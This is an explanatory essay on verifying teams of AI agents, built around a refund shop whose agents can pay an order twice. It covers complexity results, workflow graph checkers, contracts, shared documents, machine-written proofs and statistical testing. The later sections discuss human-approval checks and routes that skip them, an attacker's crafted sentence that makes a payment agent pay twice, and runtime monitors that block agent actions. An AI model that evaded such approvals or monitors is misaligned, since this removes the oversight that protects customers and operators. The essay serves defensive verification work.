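These figures assume that it matters which agent starts where. In Wareham and Vardy's version it doesn't, because a successful team must succeed from any arrangement of its members in the starting area. Only the number of agents of each kind then matters. With a library of five kinds, there are about 4.6 million possible teams of a hundred agents, and this number grows roughly as the fourth power of the team size, so quite large teams are manageable. Because the exponent rises with the size of the library, this calculation doesn't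 settle whether a small library is enough for fixed-parameter tractability, which Wareham and Vardy leave open.

The library can also be very long if the robots are simple enough, because many of its entries must then behave identically. Suppose robots have one state, can't write, and sense only their own square, which has one of two types. Each robot picks one of five moves for each type, so only 25 behaviours are possible. If the robots also sense the four neighbouring squares, each of which may hold another robot, there are 162 situations to respond to and about 10¹¹³ possible behaviours. The problem is still fixed-parameter tractable, but an algorithm that lists every behaviour would be too slow to use.

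All the known fixed-parameter algorithms for these problems list the candidates and test each one. Wareham had warned in *Exploring Algorithmic Options for the Efficient Design and Reconfiguration* that tractability results like these are fragile, since an innocuous change to the world, the task or the robots can violate an algorithm's assumptions. Wareham and Vardy think their own results apply broadly, because the algorithms depend only on the number of candidates. Listing the candidates does work for any kind of agent, but testing them is more fragile because it assumes deterministic agents, a known environment and a step bound. If a firm has only ten candidate teams but doesn't know what emails its customers will send, testing even one team can be coNP-complete.

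### Crowds of identical agents

The restrictions so far assume that the auditor knows how many agents there are. The refund shop runs extra copies of its intake agent on busy days, so its auditor may want an answer that holds for any number of copies. Checking a property for every number of copies can be easier than checking it for one team, even though it covers infinitely many teams.

Theorists have studied teams of simple agents in a model where identical agents meet in pairs. Each agent has a finite set of states and no name. At a meeting, called a rendez-vous, one agent sends a message directly to the other, and both may change state. Because the agents are indistinguishable, a configuration only has to record how many are in each state. Thirty agents with three states have 496 such configurations, compared with about 206 trillion if each agent had a name.

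Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) point out in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols is Easy* that checking most properties is PSPACE-complete for a fixed starting configuration. But checking whether a crowd of some size can ever get at least one agent into a given state takes only polynomial time. A program can keep a list of reachable states, starting with the initial one. Whenever agents in two listed states could meet, it adds the states that the meeting would put them in, until there is nothing new to add. This method, which is similar to Spera's for capabilities, works because the crowd can be as large as needed, so there can always be enough spare agents in every listed state. In a team of fixed size, an agent needed for one meeting may be unavailable for another.

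Checking whether *exactly* one agent can be in the state is harder, because all the spare agents must end up somewhere else. This problem is non-elementary, which means the time needed to solve it grows faster than 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and every taller tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Spare agents also make it impossible for such a crowd to guarantee that only one agent does a job. If some crowd can get one agent into a given state, a crowd twice as large can get two there at once, by behaving like two separate crowds. So if a shop ran only identical agents of this kind, and one could ever pay order 17, then with enough copies two could pay it at the same time.

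### Finding a team size that settles the rest

Another way to deal with every team size is to find a cut-off, a size beyond which a property always holds. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, asked whether a given set of rules has a cut-off for the property that all the agents can get from the initial state to a final state.

Suppose the only rule is that two unfinished agents can meet and both finish. The whole team can finish if it has an even number of agents, but not if it has an odd number, so there is no cut-off. If a finished agent can also meet an unfinished one and make it finish, then any team of two or more can finish, and two is a cut-off.

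Horn and Sangnier proved that for crowds without a leader, two consecutive sizes are enough to establish a cut-off. If teams of n and n + 1 agents can finish, every team of n² or more can too, because it can split into groups of those two sizes. With groups of three and four, for example, nine agents can split into 3 + 3 + 3, ten into 3 + 3 + 4, and eleven into 3 + 4 + 4.

Their method for deciding whether a cut-off exists could take exponential memory. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that solves easier versions of the problem instead. For rules without cycles, there are two versions. The first allows fractions of a meeting. The second requires whole numbers but allows negative ones, and it may use only the kinds of meeting that occur in the fractional solution. Both are easy to solve, and there is a cut-off exactly when both have solutions. In the pairs example,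 the first version has a solution because finishing one agent takes half a meeting. The second has none because no whole number of meetings finishes exactly one agent, which correctly shows that there is no cut-off. The method for general rules is more complicated but still takes polynomial time.

The cut-off may be exponentially large in the size of the rules, so an auditor who knows that one exists may still be unable to simulate a team of that size. This kind of cut-off also shows only that every large enough team can finish through some sequence of meetings, whereas the auditor usually wants to know that the team will behave properly however the meetings turn out.

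*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) uses cut-offs for properties that must hold on every run. The agents all follow one template, and each action involves either a single agent or all of them at once. In the paper's example, robots move along a track and must stop on square 2, 3 or 4, although their position sensors can be wrong by one square. Each robot stops as soon as its sensor shows 3 or more. A reading of 3 means that the robot has reached at least square 2, and on square 4 the reading is never below 3, so the robot always stops in time. The framework can also express questions about what the robots know, such as whether a stopped robot knows that all the others are within squares 2 to 4. Checking a single team of the cut-off size then answers the question for every number of robots.

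The problem is undecidable for multi-agent systems in general, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio restrict both the agents and the questions. For instance, they exclude questions about what happens at the next step, because a formula could use such steps to count the agents. Horn and Sangnier note that many systems have no cut-off even for basic properties.

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that cut-off methods can stop without an answer for some classes of agents. Their alternative searches backwards from the unsafe configurations for configurations that could lead to them. If the search reaches a starting configuration, the system is unsafe for some number of agents, and if it runs out of new configurations first, the system is safe for every number. The search always ends if the rules and the definition of "unsafe"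 satisfy a condition on their form, which Felli and colleagues call locality.

One of their examples shows why testing with too few agents is risky. A cannon guards a position with two approaches. It blocks one approach with a pulse and fires at any robots on the other, destroying at least one with each shot. A lone robot can't get through, but two that arrive together may. Similarly, a single copy of the refund shop's repaired intake agent avoids duplicate claims, but two copies may create them.

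### A shared value that any agent can overwrite

*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems* (Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar, 2013) studies the closest of these models to environment-based stigmergy. A leader and any number of identical workers communicate only through one shared memory cell, which can hold finitely many values. Any agent can read or overwrite the cell at any time and at any speed. No agent can do both in one uninterrupted action, so another agent may always act between a read and the write that follows it. The auditor wants to know whether, for any number of workers, an agent can ever write a particular value that signals an error.

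If every agent has finitely many states, proving that no error can occur is coNP-complete. This may seem surprisingly easy, since many questions about a fixed number of such agents are harder. Horn and Sangnier report that checking whether something eventually happens in a shared-memory system is PSPACE-complete when the number of processes is known, but in NP when the number is left unspecified.

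The reason is again the supply of spare agents. Suppose one worker reads "ready" and later writes "done". A second worker can read "ready" right after the first, then wait before writing "done". With enough such workers, "done" can reappear in the cell whenever it's needed, so once any worker has written a value, the auditor can treat that value as permanently available. Esparza and colleagues prove that the leader can't distinguish an unlimited crowd from a small group of stand-ins, with at most one for each value the cell can hold.

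The evidence that a team can fail is therefore short. It consists mainly of the order in which the workers first write each value and a short sequence of actions leading to each of those writes. Given this evidence, a program can quickly check whether the leader's rules allow an error. Finding such evidence is a search problem in NP, so Esparza and colleagues suggest using satisfiability solvers.

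The problem is still coNP-hard, because the leader can use the workers to store truth values for the variables in a formula. For the formula from the first section, the leader starts by writing "x?" in the cell. Some workers reply "x is true" and others "x is false", overwriting one another. The leader reads whichever reply is there and confirms it, and any worker that reads the confirmation gives that answer from then on. After doing the same for y and z, the leader asks for the values again, clause by clause, and writes the error value only if every clause contains a true term. An error is therefore possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

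The problem stays coNP-complete even if every agent can run any program, provided each takes at most k steps and the limit is written out as k marks. The whole run can still be very long, because the number of workers is unlimited. If the agents have no step limit but each has a stack, a memory in which only the most recent item is accessible, the problem is PSPACE-complete. *On parametrized verification of asynchronous, shared-memory pushdown systems* (2016) extends the analysis of agents with stacks to more properties.

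Locks make the general problem harder. A lock lets a worker read a message and erase it in one uninterrupted action, so if the leader writes "you are worker 1", only one worker receives it. The leader can then give each worker it needs a different name, so copycats can no longer stand in for one another. Checking finite-state agents becomes PSPACE-hard, and checking agents with stacks becomes undecidable.

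This is a problem for the refund shop, whose duplicate claims arise because two intake agents can both search the folder before either files a claim. A lock that made "search and file" one uninterrupted action would prevent that, but Esparza and colleagues' method would no longer cover the shop. The shop should still use the lock, because without it a fast check would only confirm that the shop can pay twice. Their result concerns the hardest systems with locks, and a shop that uses one lock for one purpose may be easy to check. The shop's folder also differs from their model because it keeps many separate files, while the model's cell holds only the latest value.

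### What an orchestrating agent changes

Many designs have one agent that hands out work and collects the results. Esparza and colleagues had such an arrangement in mind, namely a base station that coordinates large numbers of cheap wireless sensors. In the theory, a leader is a single agent with its own rules, and its presence can change the difficulty of checking every team size:

| Communication | Question | Without a leader | With a leader |
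|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings in which sender and receiver have different roles | Can all agents finish, in every large enough team? | Polynomial time | Decidable but non-elementary |
| Meetings in which the two roles are interchangeable | Can all agents finish, in every large enough team? | Polynomial time, and very fast with many processors | NP-complete |
| One shared cell, without locks | Is an error impossible for every team size? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

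Balasubramanian and colleagues proved the leaderless results for meetings and the NP-completeness result, and the non-elementary bound comes from Horn and Sangnier. The polynomial-time result for a leaderless shared cell can be derived with the list method above if the program also lists every value workers can write and lets any worker read a listed value.

A leader makes these problems harder because, unlike a crowd, it can't be doubled or split between independent groups. It can also use the crowd as a set of counters. In Horn and Sangnier's proof, the number of workers in each state is the value of a counter, which the leader changes by moving workers between states. To carry out the instruction "subtract one from A and add two to B", it sends one worker from state A to the final state and then moves two workers from a reserve into state B. Because the workers store the numbers, the leader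 needs only enough memory to keep track of its place in the instructions. Together, they can simulate a Petri net, a standard model of concurrent systems, and predicting what a Petri net can reach is non-elementary.

Like this leader, an orchestrating agent is unique, has its own instructions and decides what other agents do next. But the theorem is not a good argument against orchestrators, because the hard cases need an unlimited supply of workers. A crowd of fixed size can only count up to a fixed number. Suppose an orchestrator has 50 states and may use at most twenty identical workers, each with ten states. The system then has about 500 million configurations, which a program can search exhaustively. If the workers had separate names or memories, there could be 5 × 10²¹ configurations, far too many to list.

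The non-elementary bound also applies specifically to the question of whether all the workers can finish. Whether any agent can cause an error may be much easier to determine, as it is with the shared cell. A class of systems with leaders always includes leaders that do nothing, so adding a leader can never make the general problem easier, even when it simplifies a particular system. For example, if an orchestrator calls the refund shop's three agents in a fixed order and waits for each to finish, only one order of actions is possible, compared with trillions if the agents take ten actions each and can take turns freely.

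To apply these results to an orchestrated system, an auditor therefore needs to know whether the number of workers has a limit and whether the workers are interchangeable. An orchestrator that gives each worker its own name, task list or memory makes the workers distinguishable, so the fast methods for anonymous crowds no longer apply.

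## Building deployed agent systems so that they can be checked

Developers can restrict a system before anyone audits it. One way is to specify in advance which steps may follow which, and several popular toolkits for building agents already work this way. The developer writes these rules as a workflow, and the language models work inside the steps. The models' text is still unpredictable, but they can't get from reading an email to making a payment by a sequence of steps that the workflow doesn't allow.

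### Searching a workflow graph

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such workflows. It converts a workflow written with any of four toolkits (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK) into a graph. Each step becomes a node labelled by kind, such as model call, tool or human approval, and each permitted transition becomes an edge. A developer using a general-purpose model checker would have to write a model of the workflow by hand, which took about 60 lines for one workflow of eight steps.

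The refund shop could be a workflow with five nodes: start, check, approve, pay and end. A claim normally passes through them in that order, and a person signs off at "approve". Suppose a developer later adds an edge straight from "check" to "pay" so that small refunds don't have to wait.

The shop's rule is that nobody gets paid before a person has approved the claim. We can express this as an automaton, a small machine that reads the steps in order and stores only what is needed to check the rule. It starts in the state "unapproved". It switches to "approved" when it reads "approve", and to "violated" if it reads "pay" while still unapproved. The checker then explores the product of the workflow and the automaton, in which each state pairs a workflow node with an automaton state.

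| Pair | Reached from |
|---|---|
| start, unapproved | (beginning) |
| check, unapproved | start, unapproved |
| approve, approved | check, unapproved |
| pay, **violated** | check, unapproved |
| pay, approved | approve, approved |
| end, approved | pay, approved |

The search has found a violation, and tracing it back through the second column gives the offending route: start, check, pay. If the developer removes the shortcut, the search ends after five pairs without a violation. The number of pairs cannot exceed the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, which is 15 here, so for a fixed rule the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Joining rules with "and" multiplies their numbers of states, so ten rules with three states each would need 59,049 states. An auditor can avoid this by checking the rules one at a time.

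None of the seven forms in the tool's policy language directly expresses "not before". For approvals, Xavier and colleagues provide a simpler check that needs no automaton. The tool deletes every human node and searches again from the start. If it can still reach a payment, some route avoids the human. Here, the search can reach "pay" after "approve" is deleted only if the shortcut is in place.

They tried the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they had written themselves and seeded with typical mistakes. Five had structural defects, such as a drafting step with no edge to the sending step, or a brainstorming loop with no exit. Ten had no human approval step. The tool can therefore find such mistakes, but these counts don't measure how common they are in real systems. The product search never visited more than 24 pairs, and it found a missing review that ten random runs of the same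 workflow had not exposed. The tool checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but those graphs were artificial, and the times cover only the structural checks, not the product search.

A pass covers every route through the graph, including untested ones. A failure may be a false alarm, because the models might never take the route that failed. The check also depends on reading the workflow correctly. In LangGraph, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would treat "manager_sign_off" as a model call and presumably "humanise_reply" as an approval. Labelling human steps explicitly would be more reliable.

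The search is fast because the graph leaves out the contents of the folder and everything the models write. If a customer makes the same claim twice, both claims pass through "check", "approve" and "pay", so both runs obey the rule and the shop pays twice. The search also can't cover agents that choose each step as they go. Dantas and colleagues count 15 studies that check plans before execution, and most of them have the same limit.

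Adding the folder to the model would bring back its 4⁴⁰ possible states, unless the auditor can safely simplify the folder. Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, proved when a detail can be dropped without changing the agents' responses: every agent must respond in the same way to situations that differ only in that detail. If the checking agent ignores when a claim arrived, the model can omit arrival times. If the agent skips claims more than a day old, the model has to record whether each claim is fresh or stale, but not its exact arrival time. To follow a run over several steps, the simplified model must also change in step with the real folder. The theorems cover agents that act one at a time, so they don't extend to two intake agents working at once.

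### Contracts between steps

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models some of what passes between the steps. It gives each step a contract, with preconditions that must hold before the step and postconditions that should hold after it. The contracts are written in Lean, a language whose proofs can be checked by a small program. The tool then tries to prove that the earlier steps' postconditions supply everything each step requires. For example, the payment step might require an order number, an amount and an approval. If it also required a bank reference that no earlier step produces, the workflow would fail this check.

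The contracts also record which steps have access to which information. In one workflow for fixing software, the last step was meant to verify the repair using evidence from an earlier step. The instructions read sensibly, but the workflow used a kind of step that doesn't share conversation history, so the last step would never have received the full evidence.

Wang and colleagues assume that a language model *can* satisfy a step's postconditions whenever its preconditions hold. They don't assume that it will, and nobody proves that it fulfils this contract. If an engineer gave the intake step the postcondition "this order has no other claim", Lean would accept a proof based on that condition even if the real intake agent kept filing duplicates. After a run, a separate part of the tool tests whether each step met its contract, using Lean or ordinary programs where possible and another language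 model where not.

Workflows that passed performed better. For each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues picked three passing and three failing workflows that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and ran them with five other models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58.27% and the failing ones 43.47%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the passing workflows scored 9.07 percentage points higher. With only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the gap. The passing workflows also left more than 40% of the programming problems unsolved, so passing shows that a plan is coherent but does not show that the agents will carry it out correctly.

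### Shared documents whose copies converge

Contracts between successive steps don't describe agents that edit the same material at the same time. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents write a program together without sending one another messages. They coordinate through the shared document, which is called stigmergy. Each agent works on its own copy, and the copies exchange edits. The document is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), so merging the edits gives the same result whatever order they arrive in.

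For text, each insertion carries an identifier, and the identifiers determine the final order. For a field such as "who is doing this task", each write carries a counter, and the write with the highest counter is kept. A fixed rule breaks ties, such as keeping the write from the agent with the higher identity number. Under that rule, if agents 3 and 8 both claim a task with the counter at 5, every copy ends up naming agent 8, whichever write it receives first.

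When the order in which edits arrive doesn't change the final document, an auditor needs to check only one order, even though ten edits can arrive in 3,628,800. However, each agent chooses its next edit after reading its own copy, which may be slightly out of date, so timing can still affect which edits the agents make.

The agents use the document to divide up the work. An agent finds an unclaimed task, writes its name in the task's owner field, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the field again. It starts work only if its name is still there. Pugachev proves that at most one agent can succeed if all copies of the document match by the second reading. But he reports that updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to spread, and 200 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. If two agents claim a task 10 milliseconds apart and the updates take 100 milliseconds, each agent still sees its own name, and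 both start work. The copies soon show the same owner, but by then both agents may have paid the refund.

Pugachev ran 600 trials on six small web-programming tasks, half of them with agents working in parallel. The copies converged every time, and nobody had to merge edits by hand. But identical copies can all contain the same broken program. Two agents may declare the same variable, or one may pass text to a function that another wrote for numbers. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates a conflict rate of 5–10%. He also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5–10% if they measure the same thing, so the true rate is unclear. In a refund folder of this kind, two intake agents could file separate claims for one order, and every copy of the folder would correctly show both.

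### Asking the developer for a proof

An auditor could ask the developer to prove that the system has no violations, and then only check the proof instead of searching for violations. Short evidence is enough to show a violation, such as a set of emails that anyone can replay, but there may be no short proof that a system is safe. If every safe system with a step limit had a short proof of safety that could be checked quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists think is false.

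A proof format only has to work for the safe system the developer builds, not for every safe system, and the developer can design that system with the proof in mind.

Suppose the shop's agents can't reach the bank directly and have to call a payment tool, which is a short piece of ordinary code with a permanent list of paid orders. When an agent asks the tool to pay order 17, the tool checks whether 17 is on the list. If it is, the tool rejects the request. Otherwise it adds 17 to the list and pays. No other request can interrupt it between the check and the payment. This design makes it easy to prove that the shop never pays an order twice, because the first payment puts the order on the list permanently and the tool then rejects any later request to pay it.

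The rule against paying twice holds for any number of agents, emails and days, even if an attacker controls the agents, as long as the tool is the only way to pay. Predicting whether a given team will ever try to pay twice is as hard as before, but the rule holds whether or not it tries.

The guarantee covers less than the shop wants. A tool that refused every payment would also satisfy it, so it doesn't ensure that customers with valid claims get their money. The developer's tool would also refuse the second refund to a customer who returned two items from the same order in different weeks. The developer could list items instead of orders, but would then have to trust the agents to identify the item correctly.

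The auditor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs well suited to language models, because if a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The auditor can therefore accept a proof millions of lines long without reading it, but still has to read the statement it proves.

### What AI-written proofs cover

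For a long time the cost of writing proofs made this impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash.

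OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) outlines the method, which turns each of these tests into a general statement. A test shows that the program did not fail on the inputs somebody tried, while the general statement covers every input up to 64 megabytes. Claude proved it in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. The proof is about 600,000 lines long, for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

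Inputs of that size have more than 2 to the power 500 million possible contents, far more than the shop's 2⁴⁰ sets of emails. The proofs don't contradict the hardness theorems, which concern the worst programs anyone could write. But the proofs show that a vast number of possible inputs needn't prevent a proof for software that people actually use, even when its developers never planned for it to be proved.

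According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, in a model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most companies run their software on other processors. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof that covers an entire Linux process on x86, an instruction set that is harder to model but much more widely used. Anthropic's test programs also run as a single thread, so the proofs don't cover several programs acting at once, which is where many of a team's problems arise.

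In an agent system, proofs like these could cover the ordinary code around the models. In the refund shop, this code includes the payment tool, the script that calls the agents and the program that opens customers' attachments. A proof for the attachment program could rule out memory errors that a malicious file might exploit, but it would not restrict what a language model does after reading the file. The model could still approve a false claim, even if the software running it never crashed.

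A double refund doesn't crash anything either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The shop could have a valid proof that none of the programs it runs will crash and still refund the customer twice.

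Some of this work has already been applied to the software that agents run on. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are timing faults like the one that lets two intake agents file the same claim. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but that it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

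They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but a proof from pure mathematics also supports it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checkable proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what it says, whereas there is no agreed statement of what "the shop handles refunds properly" means.

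### Proving the right statement

Someone has to translate a requirement from ordinary language into a formal statement, and language models are an obvious choice for the job. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tested how well they translate descriptions of planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into PDDL, a formal language that automated planners can read. A program then checked whether each translation described the same task as a correct version.

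OpenAI's GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, and a planner could solve the resulting problem in 94.4%. Only 24.8% described the right task, so nearly three quarters of GPT-4o's solvable problems described the wrong one. The best model in the study, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra training on such translations, described the right task in 34.2% of cases.

For example, in one of the tasks, block 2 sits on block 3, another block stands alone, and the goal is to turn each stack upside down. The formal goal has to include "block 3 is on block 2". If a translation leaves out only that condition, a planner can move block 2 to the table. The plan is then valid because every remaining condition holds, but the two blocks are no longer stacked.

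These percentages are from 2024 models, and many of the errors were in notation, because the models kept adding type labels that weren't in the task's rules. The benchmark also tests descriptions of puzzles rather than safety rules. Dantas and colleagues still regard specification as the main bottleneck in checking agents, and they found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

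A more recent result is much better, though the task was easier. Wang and colleagues checked the contracts in their experiments by hand and found that 36 of the 1,460 conditions (2.47%) were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had written both the workflows and the conditions, so it didn't have to work out what a customer or manager meant. There were still three errors per workflow on average, and 34 of the 36 made a condition too permissive, which can let a faulty workflow pass. Correcting the errors changed none of the verdicts in this case.

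People make such mistakes too. One of the example policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote for their checker is labelled "Deploy approval". In their notation, it requires an approval at some point *after* each deployment. The checker would therefore correctly pass a workflow that releases new software first and gets a person's approval afterwards.

In the original refund shop, "No claim is paid twice" is true but "No order is refunded twice" is false, because the customer's two emails produced two claims for the same order and the payment agent paid each claim once. A developer could submit a correct proof of the first statement, and an auditor who mistook it for the second might cancel the tests that would have exposed the Wednesday refund, leaving the shop worse off than with no proof.

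The simplest way for an auditor to test a statement before relying on it is to check whether it rules out a recorded run that everyone agrees was bad. This is quick because it involves only one run, even when proving the statement for all runs is hard. The Monday and Wednesday emails would immediately show the flaw in the version about claims. The test catches only mistakes for which somebody can supply an example, so an auditor who receives a proof should also ask for the developer's records of past failures.

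## The view that testing and monitoring can replace proof

Records of past failures also make it possible to audit a team without proving anything about it. The auditor runs the team many times on realistic inputs, counts the failures, and checks that someone can stop the team when it goes wrong. Many practitioners think this is all a company needs. The refund shop receives about 14,600 emails a year. If one in a thousand led to a mistaken refund of $50, the shop would lose about $730 a year, so it has little reason to pay for a proof that covers every possible email. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a company may accept a higher failure rate, with fewer controls, where the possible harm is minor.

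Testing also avoids the difficulty of finding the right statement to prove. Anyone can look at the shop's bank account after a simulated week and count the refunds for each order.

### Three shortcuts that Wareham rules out

Wareham's worst-case theorem concerns methods that are always fast and always right. His Result E extends it to three kinds of method that give up one of these guarantees:

| Method | What it gives up | No such method exists if |
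|---|---|---|
| Fast, with few exceptions | It is wrong on a small number of the inputs of each size | P ≠ NP |
| Fast and randomised | On any input, it has a small chance of being wrong | P ≠ NP and P = BPP |
| Randomised and always right | On any input, it has a small chance of being slow | P ≠ NP and P = BPP |

Wareham takes the first row from a known theorem, but a short argument proves it for team verification. Suppose a fast program checks teams and is wrong on at most n³ of the inputs of size n. Take a grid and team whose description has size 100, and add 22 obstacle squares, each in one of two colours that no robot's rules mention. The colours don't affect the robots, so all 4,194,304 colourings have the same correct answer. If each square adds one to the input's size, the program is wrong on at most 122³, or 1,815,848, of these versions. That is less than half, so the majority answer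 is always right. Taking a majority vote in this way for any grid and team would give a fast method that is never wrong, which can't exist if P ≠ NP.

"Few" is strict here. A program wrong on one in a million 100-bit inputs would make about 10²⁴ errors, far more than n³, so this part of Result E doesn't rule it out.

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised program can solve fast, meaning in polynomial time, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each input. Two thirds is enough because running the program 101 times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of error to less than one in a thousand. Most theorists believe that P = BPP, which means that all these problems can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness. If they are right, a fast randomised checker would imply a fast checker without randomness.

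A program that is always right but occasionally slow would have the same consequence. If it takes a minute on average, it finishes within three minutes at least two thirds of the time. If we stop it after three minutes and guess whenever it hasn't finished, we have a fast program that is usually right.

Result E covers the problems that Wareham had already proved hard: checking a team with no step bound, and choosing a robot's rules or a mixed team even with a step bound. It rules out methods that would work for every team or nearly every team. An auditor usually has one team with a step bound and a supply of realistic emails, and wants to know how often the team fails on such emails. Because the bound makes each run quick to simulate, the auditor can estimate the failure rate by running the team on a random sample of emails, which Result E does not rule out.

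### How many runs an estimate takes

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate to within a chosen margin. With N independent runs, the chance that the measured failure rate differs from the true rate by at least ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this requires N = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs.

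The formula doesn't depend on the size of the team or the number of possible emails, so the same 18,400 runs are enough whether there are 2⁴⁰ possible sets of emails or 2⁴⁰⁰. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Sampling therefore can't settle whether a rate is just above or just below a threshold, the question that makes exact probabilistic checking PP-complete.

Fewer runs are enough if the team fails in none of them. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would raise this limit to about 0.16%.

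If each run simulates one day at the shop, a rate of 0.1% still allows a 31% chance of at least one bad day in a year. The runs must also be independent. If the agents keep notes from one run to the next, 3,000 consecutive runs may behave more like one long run.

### Failures that a sample misses

A team can pass such a test and still have a failure that someone can trigger at will. Take the robot whose path depends on a formula, and suppose the formula has forty variables and exactly one solution. The robot fails on one map in 1.1 trillion, so the chance of seeing that failure in 3,000 random maps is about three in a billion. The owner can ignore the failure if the maps the robot meets in use are also random, but someone who knows the solution can supply the bad map every day.

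The measured failure rate therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the team. If no email is more than ten times as likely next year as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But an attacker can make a rare input far more common than that. Suppose a sentence that no customer has used yet makes the payment agent pay twice. Tests on past emails would show no failures from it, but once someone posts the sentence online, the failure rate depends on how many people copy it.

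Even with honest inputs, some reliability targets would take too long to confirm by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft controls whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

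Engineers had hoped to reach such targets by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were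 independent.

Testing can't establish independence at these levels either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. If two actually failed together once in 10⁷ hours, the system would be over 300 times less reliable than its owner believed, yet a test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure.

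The same problem arises when a company adds a second AI agent to check the first. If each agent independently misses 1% of duplicate claims, only one in 10,000 will get past both. If the agents run on the same model and fail on the same emails, nearly 1% may get past both. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

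Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but includes the caveat that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate that way.

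Modest reliability may be enough for the refund shop, though. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it meets even the aircraft target. If the shop will tolerate one bad day in ten years, it needs about 11,000 simulated days without a failure. At two minutes per simulated day, a hundred copies running at once would finish in under four hours. Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. Duplicate refunds are easy to check, but it is harder to judge whether a customer deserved a refund.

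### Checking each action as it happens

A runtime monitor can prevent some of the failures that testing misses. It is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and can block it before the software carries it out. For a rule such as "nobody gets paid before a person approves the claim", the monitor can run the same small automaton as a static workflow check, keep a separate state for each claim, and reject any payment for an unapproved claim.

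The monitor does only one lookup and one update per action. Checking the team in advance is hard because the checker has to predict which states the team will reach, while a monitor only has to track what has already happened. The folder may have 4⁴⁰ possible states, but it is in only one at any moment. This is also why a monitor works against an attacker, whose emails may be unlike any in the tests but must still produce a payment request to do damage.

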